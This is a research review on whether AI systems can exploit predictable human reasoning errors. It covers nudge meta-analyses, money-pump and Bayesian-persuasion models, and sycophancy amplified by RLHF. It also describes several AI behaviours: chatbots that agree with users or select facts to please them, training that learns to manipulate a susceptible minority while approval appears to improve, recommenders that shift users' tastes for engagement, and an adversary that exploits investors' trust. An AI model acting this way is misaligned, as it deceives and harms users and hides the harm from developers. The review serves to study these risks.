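# Can AI systems exploit predictable human reasoning errors, and through what channels?

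## What counts as a predictable reasoning error, and what counts as exploiting it

People make many mistakes of judgement at random, but some mistakes depart systematically from a stated standard of good reasoning, in a direction that an observer can predict. Psychologists and economists call these mistakes cognitive biases. Advertisers and fraudsters used these biases long before anyone named them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write arguments, recommend products and keep people company for months at a time, and researchers in several fields have begun to test whether these systems change people's beliefs, choices or spending through the same biases.

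A system can change minds without using any bias, as a good teacher does. It can also use a bias in a laboratory without affecting anyone's ordinary life. Evidence that a system changes minds, uses a bias or affects ordinary life is often presented as evidence for one of the others, so this section defines the terms first.

### Five predictable errors

A reasoning error is exploitable when its direction is known in advance. Suppose a thousand people guess the weight of an ox. If half guess too high and half too low, nobody can take advantage of knowing that they err. But if hearing a number beforehand pulls most guesses upward, whoever picks the number has some control over the answers.

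Framing occurs when the way the facts are described changes a person's choice, even though the facts stay the same. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation, or that 10 of 100 die. A patient who would agree after hearing the first version but refuse after hearing the second is responding to the wording. Anchoring occurs when an irrelevant number shifts a person's estimate. Researchers might ask one group whether a second-hand bicycle is worth more or less than £50, and another group whether it is worth more or less than £400. The groups' own valuations might then average £120 and £210, although neither question contained any information about the bicycle.

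A default effect occurs when people stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, describes a real case in which academic economists could pay to offset the carbon emissions of their travel to a conference. 39% paid when they had to opt in, compared with 44% when they had to opt out.

Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A coin toss that pays £150 on heads and costs £100 on tails is worth £25 on average (half of 150 minus half of 100). Someone who counts losses double values it at minus £25 (half of 150 minus half of 200) and turns it down. Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever comes immediately. Many people would take £100 today over £110 next week, but would wait the extra week if both sums were a year away. Discounting every delayed payment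 by 15% reproduces this pattern. The £110 next week is then valued at £93.50, less than £100 today, but a year out both sums are discounted equally and £110 is still worth more. Someone who discounts this way plans to wait but takes the smaller sum when the time comes, and a lender who pays out today and charges later can profit from this reversal.

In the example of the economists' fee, 44% is 5 percentage points (pp) higher than 39%. The same difference is a relative increase of about 13%, which sounds bigger. To compare outcomes on different scales, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another on that scale. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) uses sleep as an illustration. If one SD is about 100 minutes, a pill with an effect of 0.08 SD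 would add 8 minutes a night. The economists' 5 points are roughly 0.1 SD.

### How well the errors replicate, and how large they are in practice

The classic laboratory demonstrations have replicated better than many other findings in psychology. In the first Many Labs project (Klein et al., 2014), research teams retested 13 well-known effects on 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. Anchoring was at least as strong as in the original work, and framing replicated reliably but was smaller. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 4,098 people in 19 countries the 1979 problems on which the theory of loss aversion rests, and most of the results replicated in somewhat weaker form. The evidence for present bias is more mixed. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) found little of it when people chose between sums of money, but clear signs of it when they chose when to do tedious work.

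Even a robust effect varies a lot from place to place. Szaszi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a default worked in 10 of 11 groups of participants, with effects from about 0.2 to 0.9 SD. They also cite a colonoscopy programme in which patients who were mailed a ready-made appointment turned up less often than patients who had to book their own.

Effects outside the laboratory are harder to establish. Most of the evidence comes from nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Not every nudge uses a bias against anyone. A text message about a court date, for example, helps people remember it. But nudging is the largest body of work on attempts to change real behaviour through known quirks of judgement.

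*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects from about 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations (SD), which it called small to medium. *How big is the effect of a nudge?* (Collins, 2022) quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's reply that an average shift of nearly half a standard deviation from such slight interventions would be huge, and implausible. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data, correcting for the fact that studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none. The average dropped to 0.04 SD, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. The corrected average was about zero for nudges that give information or reminders. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults,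 it was 0.12 SD, and the evidence was inconclusive. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08 SD.

The near-zero average is less certain than it looks, though. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces it to statistical models that assume the true effects of nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, centring that curve near zero implies that many nudges backfired and were never published. A lopsided curve, with most nudges doing almost nothing and a few doing a lot, would fit the data about as well and imply far fewer unpublished backfires. The blog's own method, which uses only the positive results, gives an average of 0.37 SD, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.60). Because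 that average excludes nudges that backfired, it doesn't estimate the effect of a nudge picked at random.

Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #1* that the average is meaningless, whether or not it is corrected. They looked up the most and least successful food nudges in the collection. In one, a cafeteria served 50% larger portions of pasta and customers ate more (3.08 SD). In the other, a menu listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section and fewer people chose them (−0.24 SD). It is hard to say what the average of those two effects would estimate.

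DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of this problem by obtaining every trial, published or not, from two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. These 126 randomised trials covered 23 million people. Nudges in academic journals had raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points (pp), compared with 1.4 pp in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the remainder to differences in the nudges themselves. Uri and colleagues later showed that a single badly controlled study of organic bananas accounted for the three largest academic effects, and DellaVigna and Linos agreed that the academic average is 6.4 pp without the faulty studies. The government figure is unchanged and is the best single guide to what a typical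 nudge does at scale. It is less informative about defaults, which DellaVigna and Linos appear to have excluded, judging by their *Supplement to "RCTs to Scale"* (2022).

Later results have mostly been similar. Szaszi and colleagues report an average effect of 0.23 SD for preregistered nudge studies. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses covering incentives and training as well as nudges, and their average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, found no average effect left in their field.

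For AI, the spread of nudge effects matters more than their average. On the 2022 corrections, 95% of true effects would lie between −0.92 and 1.08 SD, and nobody can reliably predict where a new one will fall. A system that can try thousands of wordings and keep the ones that work doesn't need to predict this, unlike a government office that picks one letter and posts it. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that click rates and signs of agreement in conversation would give such a system plentiful feedback that is easy to collect. Their argument is about what could happen, and the nudge trials cannot settle it.

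### Errors, or sensible shortcuts?

Some psychologists object to the word "error". Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that simple rules of thumb often beat elaborate analysis when the future is uncertain, a position summarised by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. On this view, following a default is usually reasonable, because whoever set it often knew more than the person following it. Someone who lets a number in a question influence an estimate is relying on the fact that speakers seldom mention numbers for no reason. In *Emotion Beyond Bias*, Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) discuss the related view that biases are shortcuts that suited the settings where they developed but lead to errors elsewhere. They add that such accounts of particular biases are only plausible inferences.

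The objection is a good one, but it changes how exploitation works rather than ruling it out. If following defaults is sensible because defaults are usually benign, then someone can exploit the habit by setting a harmful default. The person reasons as well as before, but someone else has changed the conditions that made the reasoning work. Anyone claiming that an AI system exploits an error therefore has to specify the setting as well as the habit.

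The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not generally gullible. They check claims against what they already believe, weigh the source, and ignore most attempts at mass persuasion, which is why propaganda and advertising achieve less than their reputation suggests. The reduced estimates of nudge effects fit this fairly well. The argument is weaker when applied to AI, because people learned these checks by dealing with other people. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that a system rewarded for persuading could find gaps in human vigilance that no human persuader has found. Nobody has shown this yet, and Mercier's evidence is a reason to ask for strong proof.

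### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Google DeepMind, offer definitions that much later work on AI has adopted. Persuasion, the broadest term, is any attempt to shape a belief or action that the other person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation exploits biases and shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which means causing a false belief, is one of several means of manipulation. Someone can also manipulate without saying anything false, for example by playing on a person's loneliness to sell a subscription.

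The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum set a stricter condition for manipulation in their 2019 account, which both El-Sayed and colleagues and Jones and Bergen discuss. The manipulator must intend to exploit a weakness in someone's decision-making and must hide the attempt. They say a person who finds out afterwards feels played and cannot recognise the reasons for the decision as their own.

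Requiring either intention or secrecy for manipulation causes problems when the manipulator is a machine. If manipulation requires intention, a chatbot that learned to flatter because flattery earned good ratings may not manipulate anyone, since it is disputed whether such a system intends anything. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative outputs by their likely effect. The secrecy requirement is also doubtful, because the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation can be open. Research on nudges gives him some support. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) found across many experiments that telling people about a nudge did not weaken it. If a bias still affects people who know about it, disclosure cannot be what separates fair influence from unfair. A definition that requires neither intention nor secrecy is therefore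 more useful for AI, although it covers some conduct that people would hesitate to blame.

No definition makes it easy to tell exploitation from rational persuasion in practice. Suppose a chatbot recommends a savings fund. It says truthfully that the fund has grown by 7% a year, that withdrawals are free and that thousands of customers have stayed for a decade, but it leaves out an annual fee of 2%. Over twenty years, £10,000 would grow to about £38,700 at 7%, but only to about £26,500 at the 5% left after the fee. Every statement is a relevant fact, as rational persuasion requires. Yet together they give a false impression, and this works because people rarely ask what a list of reasons has left out.

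Few people would call the same one-sided case manipulation if a barrister made it, because everyone in court knows the barrister's role and knows that another barrister will answer. The difference is in what the listener could reasonably expect, which a transcript does not record. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as their example of a case with no clear line, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that most real conversations mix fair and unfair means. If a chatbot argues for one side in an experiment and opinions move, the experiment has shown persuasion, but whether it has shown manipulation depends on details that many experiments do not report.

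### Channels, origins and tests

An AI system's output can influence a person through four channels. The first is the arrangement of options (their order, labels and defaults), as when a shopping assistant lists the most expensive plan first. The second is what the system says. El-Sayed and colleagues see chatbots as new in this respect because, unlike printed advertisements, they can adjust their tactics to each reply. The third is the relationship that forms over weeks of contact, in which the system can influence the person in steps too small to notice. The fourth is selection over time, as in recommender systems, which choose and rank what each user sees. These channels need different kinds of evidence, because a short experiment can measure the effect of a changed default but will miss almost everything about a relationship.

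Exploitation can also be either designed or emergent. It is designed when someone builds, trains or instructs a system to use people's errors. It is emergent when a system comes to use them because doing so scores well on another objective, such as user ratings or time spent, though nobody asked for it. Jones and Bergen list three sources of persuasive behaviour in language models: examples in the text they learned from, direct reward during later training, and instructions from a user. Rewarding a model for manipulating people, or instructing it to, is designed exploitation. Learned text is harder to classify, because a model trained on a large share of the internet has absorbed many sales techniques that no developer chose to include. The distinction matters because a ban on building manipulative products would do little about a system whose makers never set out to build one.

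Three tests apply to every piece of evidence, whatever its channel or origin.

The first question is whether people's behaviour or beliefs changed at all, compared with people who did not interact with the system. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls this efficacy and separates it from propensity, which is how often a model attempts manipulation. It finds that one does not reliably predict the other.

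The second question is whether an error caused the change. Testing this requires a comparison that keeps the information fixed and varies only the suspected trigger, such as the same price list with and without an anchor, or the same plan with a different box already ticked. Without such a comparison, good arguments and exploited biases produce the same change in questionnaire answers.

The third test is whether the influence left the person worse off by their own standards. Researchers can sometimes measure this directly, in a task with a known best answer or with real money at stake. Otherwise they have to ask people what they would have chosen with full information and time to think. The answer does not follow from the other two tests. Conti and colleagues report that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours, and someone enrolled by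 default in a pension they had been meaning to start benefits from their own inertia. Harm can also occur without any reasoning error. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who follows sound advice to feed a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

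## Why an optimising system might learn to use people's errors: formal models

An optimising system adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical score, such as money earned, clicks or user approval. If people's errors affect the score, the system can raise it by exploiting those errors, whether or not anyone planned this. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have modelled the conditions under which exploiting errors raises the score. Those conditions can be compared with real life, but the models don't measure what real systems do.

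### Beating a predictable opponent

The simplest model is the money pump, which philosophers use to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives the example of an academic in 1955 who could be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. The academic prefers prestige when the salaries are close, so ranks full above associate and associate above assistant. But the pay gap between full and assistant is big enough that the academic prefers assistant to full. A dean who knows this charges the academic $20 to move from full to assistant professor, $20 to move from assistant to associate, and $20 to move from associate back to full. The academic now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

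Someone who foresees the whole sequence can escape by refusing the second swap, but a different order of offers works even on them. Suppose the dean asks for $20 to leave the academic in the full professorship, and says that refusing will bring an offer of the associate post and, if that is refused too, the assistant post. The academic can predict that they would take the assistant post over the full professorship at the last step, and would therefore take the associate post at the step before. Refusing to pay means ending up as an associate professor, so the academic pays, although turning down all three offers would have kept the full professorship for free.

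*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) shows that an exploiter can start with much less knowledge than the dean, who has to know the academic's preferences in advance. Two players repeatedly play a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which every move beats at least one other move and loses to at least one other. The exploiter doesn't know which moves beat which, and never finds out who won a round. The opponent knows the rules but follows a fixed, biased habit.

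One such habit is to play whatever would have beaten the exploiter's previous move. If the exploiter plays rock, the opponent plays paper in the next round, which reveals that paper beats rock. After trying each move once and seeing the replies, the exploiter knows what beats each move and can predict the opponent's next one. In a game with n moves, the exploiter wins every round after the first n + 1, so from the fifth round onwards in rock-paper-scissors. Other habits take longer to beat. An opponent with the gambler's fallacy, who expects the exploiter to play their least-used move next, loses every round from round 3n onwards. Against an opponent who repeats a winning move and switches after a loss or a tie, the exploiter wins all but at most 2n² − 2n + 1 rounds, which is 13 in rock-paper-scissors.

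To exploit predictable behaviour, a system also needs to know which of its responses succeed. An opponent who always plays the same move is perfectly predictable, but watching that move doesn't show what would beat it. Commercial systems usually have this information because they can track whether a customer clicked or paid.

A system doesn't need to discover a bias if its designer already has a model of it. *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2019) uses prospect theory, which holds that people are loss-averse and overweight small probabilities. In the paper's example, an option with an expected value of 2.3 feels worth 2.07, while one with an expected value of 2.5 feels worth only 1.86. The paper applies the method to police patrols, calculating how to allocate hours so that opportunistic criminals gain as little as possible. Here the exploitation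 is designed rather than learned, and many people would support its purpose.

### Steering a perfect reasoner

Removing people's biases would not stop a system from influencing them. A Bayesian is an idealised reasoner who holds beliefs as probabilities and updates them on new evidence exactly as probability theory requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that whoever chooses the evidence a Bayesian sees can still steer the Bayesian's decisions.

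In one example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants correct verdicts and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (which forensic tests to run, which witnesses to call) but must report the result honestly. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation always uncovers the truth.

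The prosecutor does best with a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows exactly how the test works, calculates that half of those 60 people are guilty, and convicts them all. The remaining 40 are certainly innocent and go free. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

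The judge has made no mistake, since each belief is correct given the evidence and the beliefs average out to the starting point (60% × 0.5 + 40% × 0 = 0.3). The prosecutor gains because the judge can only convict or acquit. Raising the judge's belief in guilt from 30% to 50% changes the verdict to a conviction, while lowering it from 30% to zero leaves the verdict the same, because the judge would have acquitted anyway. The judge reaches 70 correct verdicts out of 100, the same as with no investigation, and would have reached 100 with a fully informative one.

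Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot hide an unwelcome result, but a chatbot can look through the facts before choosing one to mention. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated conversations between a Bayesian user and a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with whatever the user says.

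The user starts undecided between two views, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round, the user voices one view, with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. If the chatbot is replying impartially, it reports one of them at random. If it is replying sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. The user assumes every reply is impartial, so each one multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 1.5 (60 divided by 40). Once one view has 12 more supporting replies than the other, the user is more than 99% sure of it.

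The simulated chatbot is not designed to promote any particular belief, but a user who drifts towards the false view by chance will voice it more often, and so hear more in its favour. Almost no simulated users became 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Making 10% of replies sycophantic was enough to raise the rate detectably.

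Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem. A single true fact picked at random favours the false view 40% of the time, but when the chatbot has two to choose from, at least one favours it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Warning users helped more. Warned users, who estimate how sycophantic the chatbot is while weighing the evidence, still went wrong more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easy to spot and the danger declined. Warned users had more trouble with a chatbot that selected true facts than with one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

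The "ideal Bayesians" of the title who did badly reasoned perfectly, but from the false premise that the chatbot was impartial. Their mistake resembles the sensible shortcut of trusting a source because such sources are usually reliable. Users who understand the source correctly are much safer. If they start at 50–50, probability theory implies that they can become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the kinds of chatbot they thought they might be facing. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates still matter, because 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

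Batista and Griffiths (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, which models a chatbot that produces examples to fit whatever hypothesis the user states. Averaged over many users, beliefs don't change, because the examples are the mixture that users already expected. Yet each user becomes surer of an early guess. They then asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three are even. Of those shown random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1 chatbot. In the most direct test of the theory, 8.4% of people whose chatbot chose examples to confirm their guesses found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those whose chatbot chose examples to contradict them, a difference that could be due to chance.

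### When approval and benefit come apart

The sycophantic chatbots in these models follow a rule that the researchers wrote. Training could produce a similar rule without anyone writing it. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well on that prediction. In simplified form, the objective is:

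expected approval = the sum, over all groups of users, of (the group's share of users) × (the chance that the group approves of the answer it gets)

The formula does not include whether the answer helped the user. This omission is harmless as long as people approve of what benefits them, but if some people misjudge what benefits them, the system can raise its score by serving them worse.

An invented example shows how few people this takes. Suppose 98% of users approve of accurate answers 60% of the time and of manipulative answers 30% of the time. The other 2% approve of accurate answers equally often, but of manipulative ones 90% of the time.

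| Strategy | Approval among the 98% | Approval among the 2% | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers for everyone | 60% | 60% | 0.600 |
| Manipulative answers for everyone | 30% | 90% | 0.312 |
| Manipulative answers for the 2% only | 60% | 90% | 0.606 |

Manipulating everyone is a poor strategy, so a system that had to treat all users alike would learn to be accurate. If it can treat users differently, it scores highest by manipulating only the 2%. If an accurate answer benefits a user by 1 and a manipulative one harms them by 1, the average benefit falls from 1.00 to 0.96 while approval rises. Williams, Carroll and colleagues have tested a similar situation by training language models on simulated user feedback.

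The example's main assumption is that the system can tell the two groups apart. It gains 30 points of approval for each susceptible user it manipulates and loses 30 for each other user it manipulates by mistake, so targeting raises average approval only if more than half of the people selected are susceptible. With only 1 susceptible user in 50, this takes an accurate test. A test that caught 90% of the susceptible users but also wrongly selected 5% of everyone else would bring average approval down to 0.591, below the average for honest answers. A conversation may reveal enough about a person to do better, but the model doesn't show this. The example also assumes that the system tries manipulative answers often enough to learn from them, and that people rate an answer before they have had a chance to regret following it.

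If those assumptions hold, the developer could easily miss what has happened. They would need roughly 100,000 ratings of each version to detect the rise from 0.600 to 0.606 reliably, and it would look like an improvement. Within the susceptible group, about 30 ratings of each kind of answer would be enough to detect the difference between 60% and 90%.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how training can turn a slight bias in people's ratings into a larger change in a model's behaviour. The training objective rewards high scores but penalises moving too far from the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

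Suppose a user states a falsehood, the original model agrees with it 20% of the time, and agreeing scores one point more than correcting. The rate of agreement rises to 40% with β = 1 and to 65% with β = 2. If the original model never agreed with falsehoods, the rate would stay at zero. More generally, weak optimisation increases agreement whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Strong optimisation can increase it even when corrections score higher on average, if a few agreeing answers score extremely well. Shapira and colleagues attribute the higher scores for agreement to the people giving the ratings, who may favour answers that endorse their own views. In their computational experiments, such score gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up tried.

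If most raters favour agreement slightly too much, the model becomes more agreeable with everybody, so this mechanism doesn't require the system to identify a susceptible minority.

### When the system can change what people want

A system that deals with the same people for months may also change their tastes. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that the second method can be available without the system using it. They call the incentive hidden if the training method gives the system no way to learn from it.

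The researchers tested this with a game in which giving up half a point now earns a full point in the next round. A learner trained only on the current round's reward should never make the sacrifice, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many learners side by side and periodically replaced the least successful with copies of the most successful. Many learners now made the sacrifice, although the rewards were the same. The outer layer had often selected learners that were profiting from their own earlier sacrifices. A developer might add such a layer just to speed up training.

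In a simulated news recommender, adding the same outer layer produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that weaker learners did not learn to exploit their influence on users. Krueger and colleagues built this influence into the simulation, where seeing an article always made a user more interested in similar ones. They based this on the illusory truth effect, a bias that makes repeated claims seem truer. Rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

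Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured what such shifts might cost users. They compared a simulated recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. The long-term system earned more engagement (7.49 against 5.71). But when the researchers scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the start, the long-term system got −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. Penalising the long-term system for moving people away from their original or natural tastes raised that score to 6.21 and reduced engagement to 5.28. ("Natural" here means the tastes that people would have developed if the recommendations had been random.)

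The simulated users adapted their tastes to what they expected to see, and the researchers deliberately made users with certain tastes easier to predict. The experiment therefore shows that long-term training can find opportunities to shift users' tastes when they exist. It doesn't show how often they exist on real platforms, or that the shift works through an error, since tastes can also change without one, as when someone watches a good documentary.

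It's also unclear whose standards should determine whether a change is harmful. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user called Bob who would hate to become a conspiracy theorist, but would be glad of it afterwards. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after that, while leaving him alone scores zero. The total for showing them is zero after two rounds and positive from the third. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a system that adds up people's reactions at the time will always choose such influence if it plans far enough ahead.

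Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but if he had started out believing in conspiracies, it could also keep him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Some reward unwanted influence, and others make the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

### Noise, learning, competition and users who leave

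Real people are less consistent than the opponents in these models. Blum and Dutz prove their results only for opponents who follow a fixed rule, and leave opponents who act partly at random to future work. The model of Wu and colleagues does include noise, since people choose each option with a probability proportional to how valuable it feels. In their example, a person picks the worse option about 53% of the time, compared with 48% if they saw the values correctly. The bias reverses the person's ranking of the two options but shifts their choice by only about 5 percentage points. That is much closer to the effects of real nudges than to winning nearly every round. A system that deals with millions of people can still profit from such a small advantage.

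People also learn. The opponents in Blum and Dutz's model never notice that they keep losing, whereas real players would probably change tactics or stop playing. But learning gives only partial protection. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who had been warned caught the most flattering chatbots but had more trouble with moderately flattering ones. If real users behave the same way, their vigilance would favour subtle over crude exploitation.

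Competition is a stronger objection. If a second dean offered the same swaps for $19 and a third for $18, the fee would soon fall to almost nothing. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) shows that competitive markets protect consumers from many forms of exploitation, even consumers with unusual preferences. But in an earlier version, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, people can still be led through a series of losing trades if they misjudge their own future behaviour, as someone with present bias does when they expect to be patient next week.

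Competition between AI systems may also force them to be informative. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches this result for providers whose aims differ from the user's, assuming their distortions roughly cancel out, as a prosecutor's and a defence lawyer's might. The assumption would fail if every provider earned more from longer conversations or higher ratings, because they would all distort in the same direction. In the example with the 2%, a company that refused to manipulate anyone would have slightly lower approval than its rivals.

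Finally, dissatisfied users can leave, but whether this restrains a system depends on what its score includes. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a recommender that gains clicks from misleading headlines but later loses its users' trust. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses these headlines, while one that looks further ahead avoids them. However, looking further ahead can also make it worthwhile to turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, users who disliked the top article came back less often, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of user remained. The system was scored on its accuracy with the remaining users, even though losing the others might have reduced total revenue.

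## Experiments in which AI steers choices by using known biases

Researchers specify the opponents' habits in the formal models, but real people's habits have to be discovered. In 2020, three researchers showed that a machine could discover them using only a record of people's past choices. Later experiments used chatbots to steer people's choices. Nearly all of these experiments used systems that someone had built or instructed to influence people, so they test deliberate exploitation.

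### Learning people's habits and playing against them

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) recorded people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions and fitted a small recurrent neural network to the records. The network kept a running summary of the game so far and used it to predict the player's next move. The researchers then froze this network and used it as a simulated player to train a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The adversary controlled what the simulated player saw or won, and earned a reward whenever the simulated player did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than volunteers could have sat through. After training, the adversary played against real people.

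In the first game, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had not. The adversary tried to make them favour one square, the target, but had to place exactly 25 smiley faces on each. The 157 participants picked the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from someone with no preference.

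In simulations, the adversary steered players to the target square by first rewarding it several times in a row. Once a player had settled there, the adversary placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so the player missed most of them. If the player strayed, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, win nothing and go straight back. For them, the adversary put a reward on the other square on the turn right after they tried it.

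The second game tested self-control. People had to press a key when they saw a common picture and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could only change the order of the pictures. It moved more of the rare ones towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out so that people didn't expect them. People made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

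In the third game, people played ten rounds as investors. Each round they received 20 units and could send any amount to a trustee, who received triple that amount and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, used the same information about how investors behave to narrow the gap between them. If an investor sent 10 units, for example, it tended to return about a third of the 30 it received, leaving each player with about 20.

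These results show that the AI changed people's choices, but it is harder to say whether it did so by exploiting their errors. Dezfouli and colleagues leave the connection with the traditional list of cognitive biases to future research. In the game with the squares, a player who had won often on the left and hardly ever on the right had a decent reason to prefer the left. The evidence was true but selected, as it was for the judge in the Bayesian persuasion example. If the players made a mistake, it was to assume that the rewards did not depend on their own behaviour.

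One comparison suggests that the adversary exploited something specific to people. The researchers trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm, and it pushed that algorithm to the target 73% of the time. It succeeded only 58% of the time against the simulated humans, and the adversary trained on humans succeeded only 55% of the time against the algorithm. A strategy that worked on any learner would have transferred better between the two.

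A simple hand-written rule can also steer choices, without a neural network. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, entered a competition built around the same game, with the same limit of 25 rewards per side. They based their rule on a hunch that people like regularity. The program first rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, and so on, which gave players a pattern to discover. Clicking on the other side interrupted the pattern, which resumed only when the player returned to the target. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same rate as with the trained adversary, although nobody tested both methods on the same group of people.

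That study also measured how much players lost by being steered. The 262 players who faced the program won about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have won by choosing at random. Those who divided their clicks fairly evenly won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. The difference was worth about three cents, but it was a loss by the players' own standard, since they were trying to win as much as they could. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think attraction to patterns explains the result, but acknowledge that they did not isolate this cause. Players may have wanted a sense of control, disliked uncertainty, or gone where they had been winning.

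*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), a second paper from the competition, reached a different conclusion: mathematical models of choice steered people better than psychological principles did. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that this paper covers the part of the competition in which entrants fixed every reward in advance, whereas the hand-written program could react to each click. If so, the ability to respond to a person mattered at least as much as the theory behind the responses.

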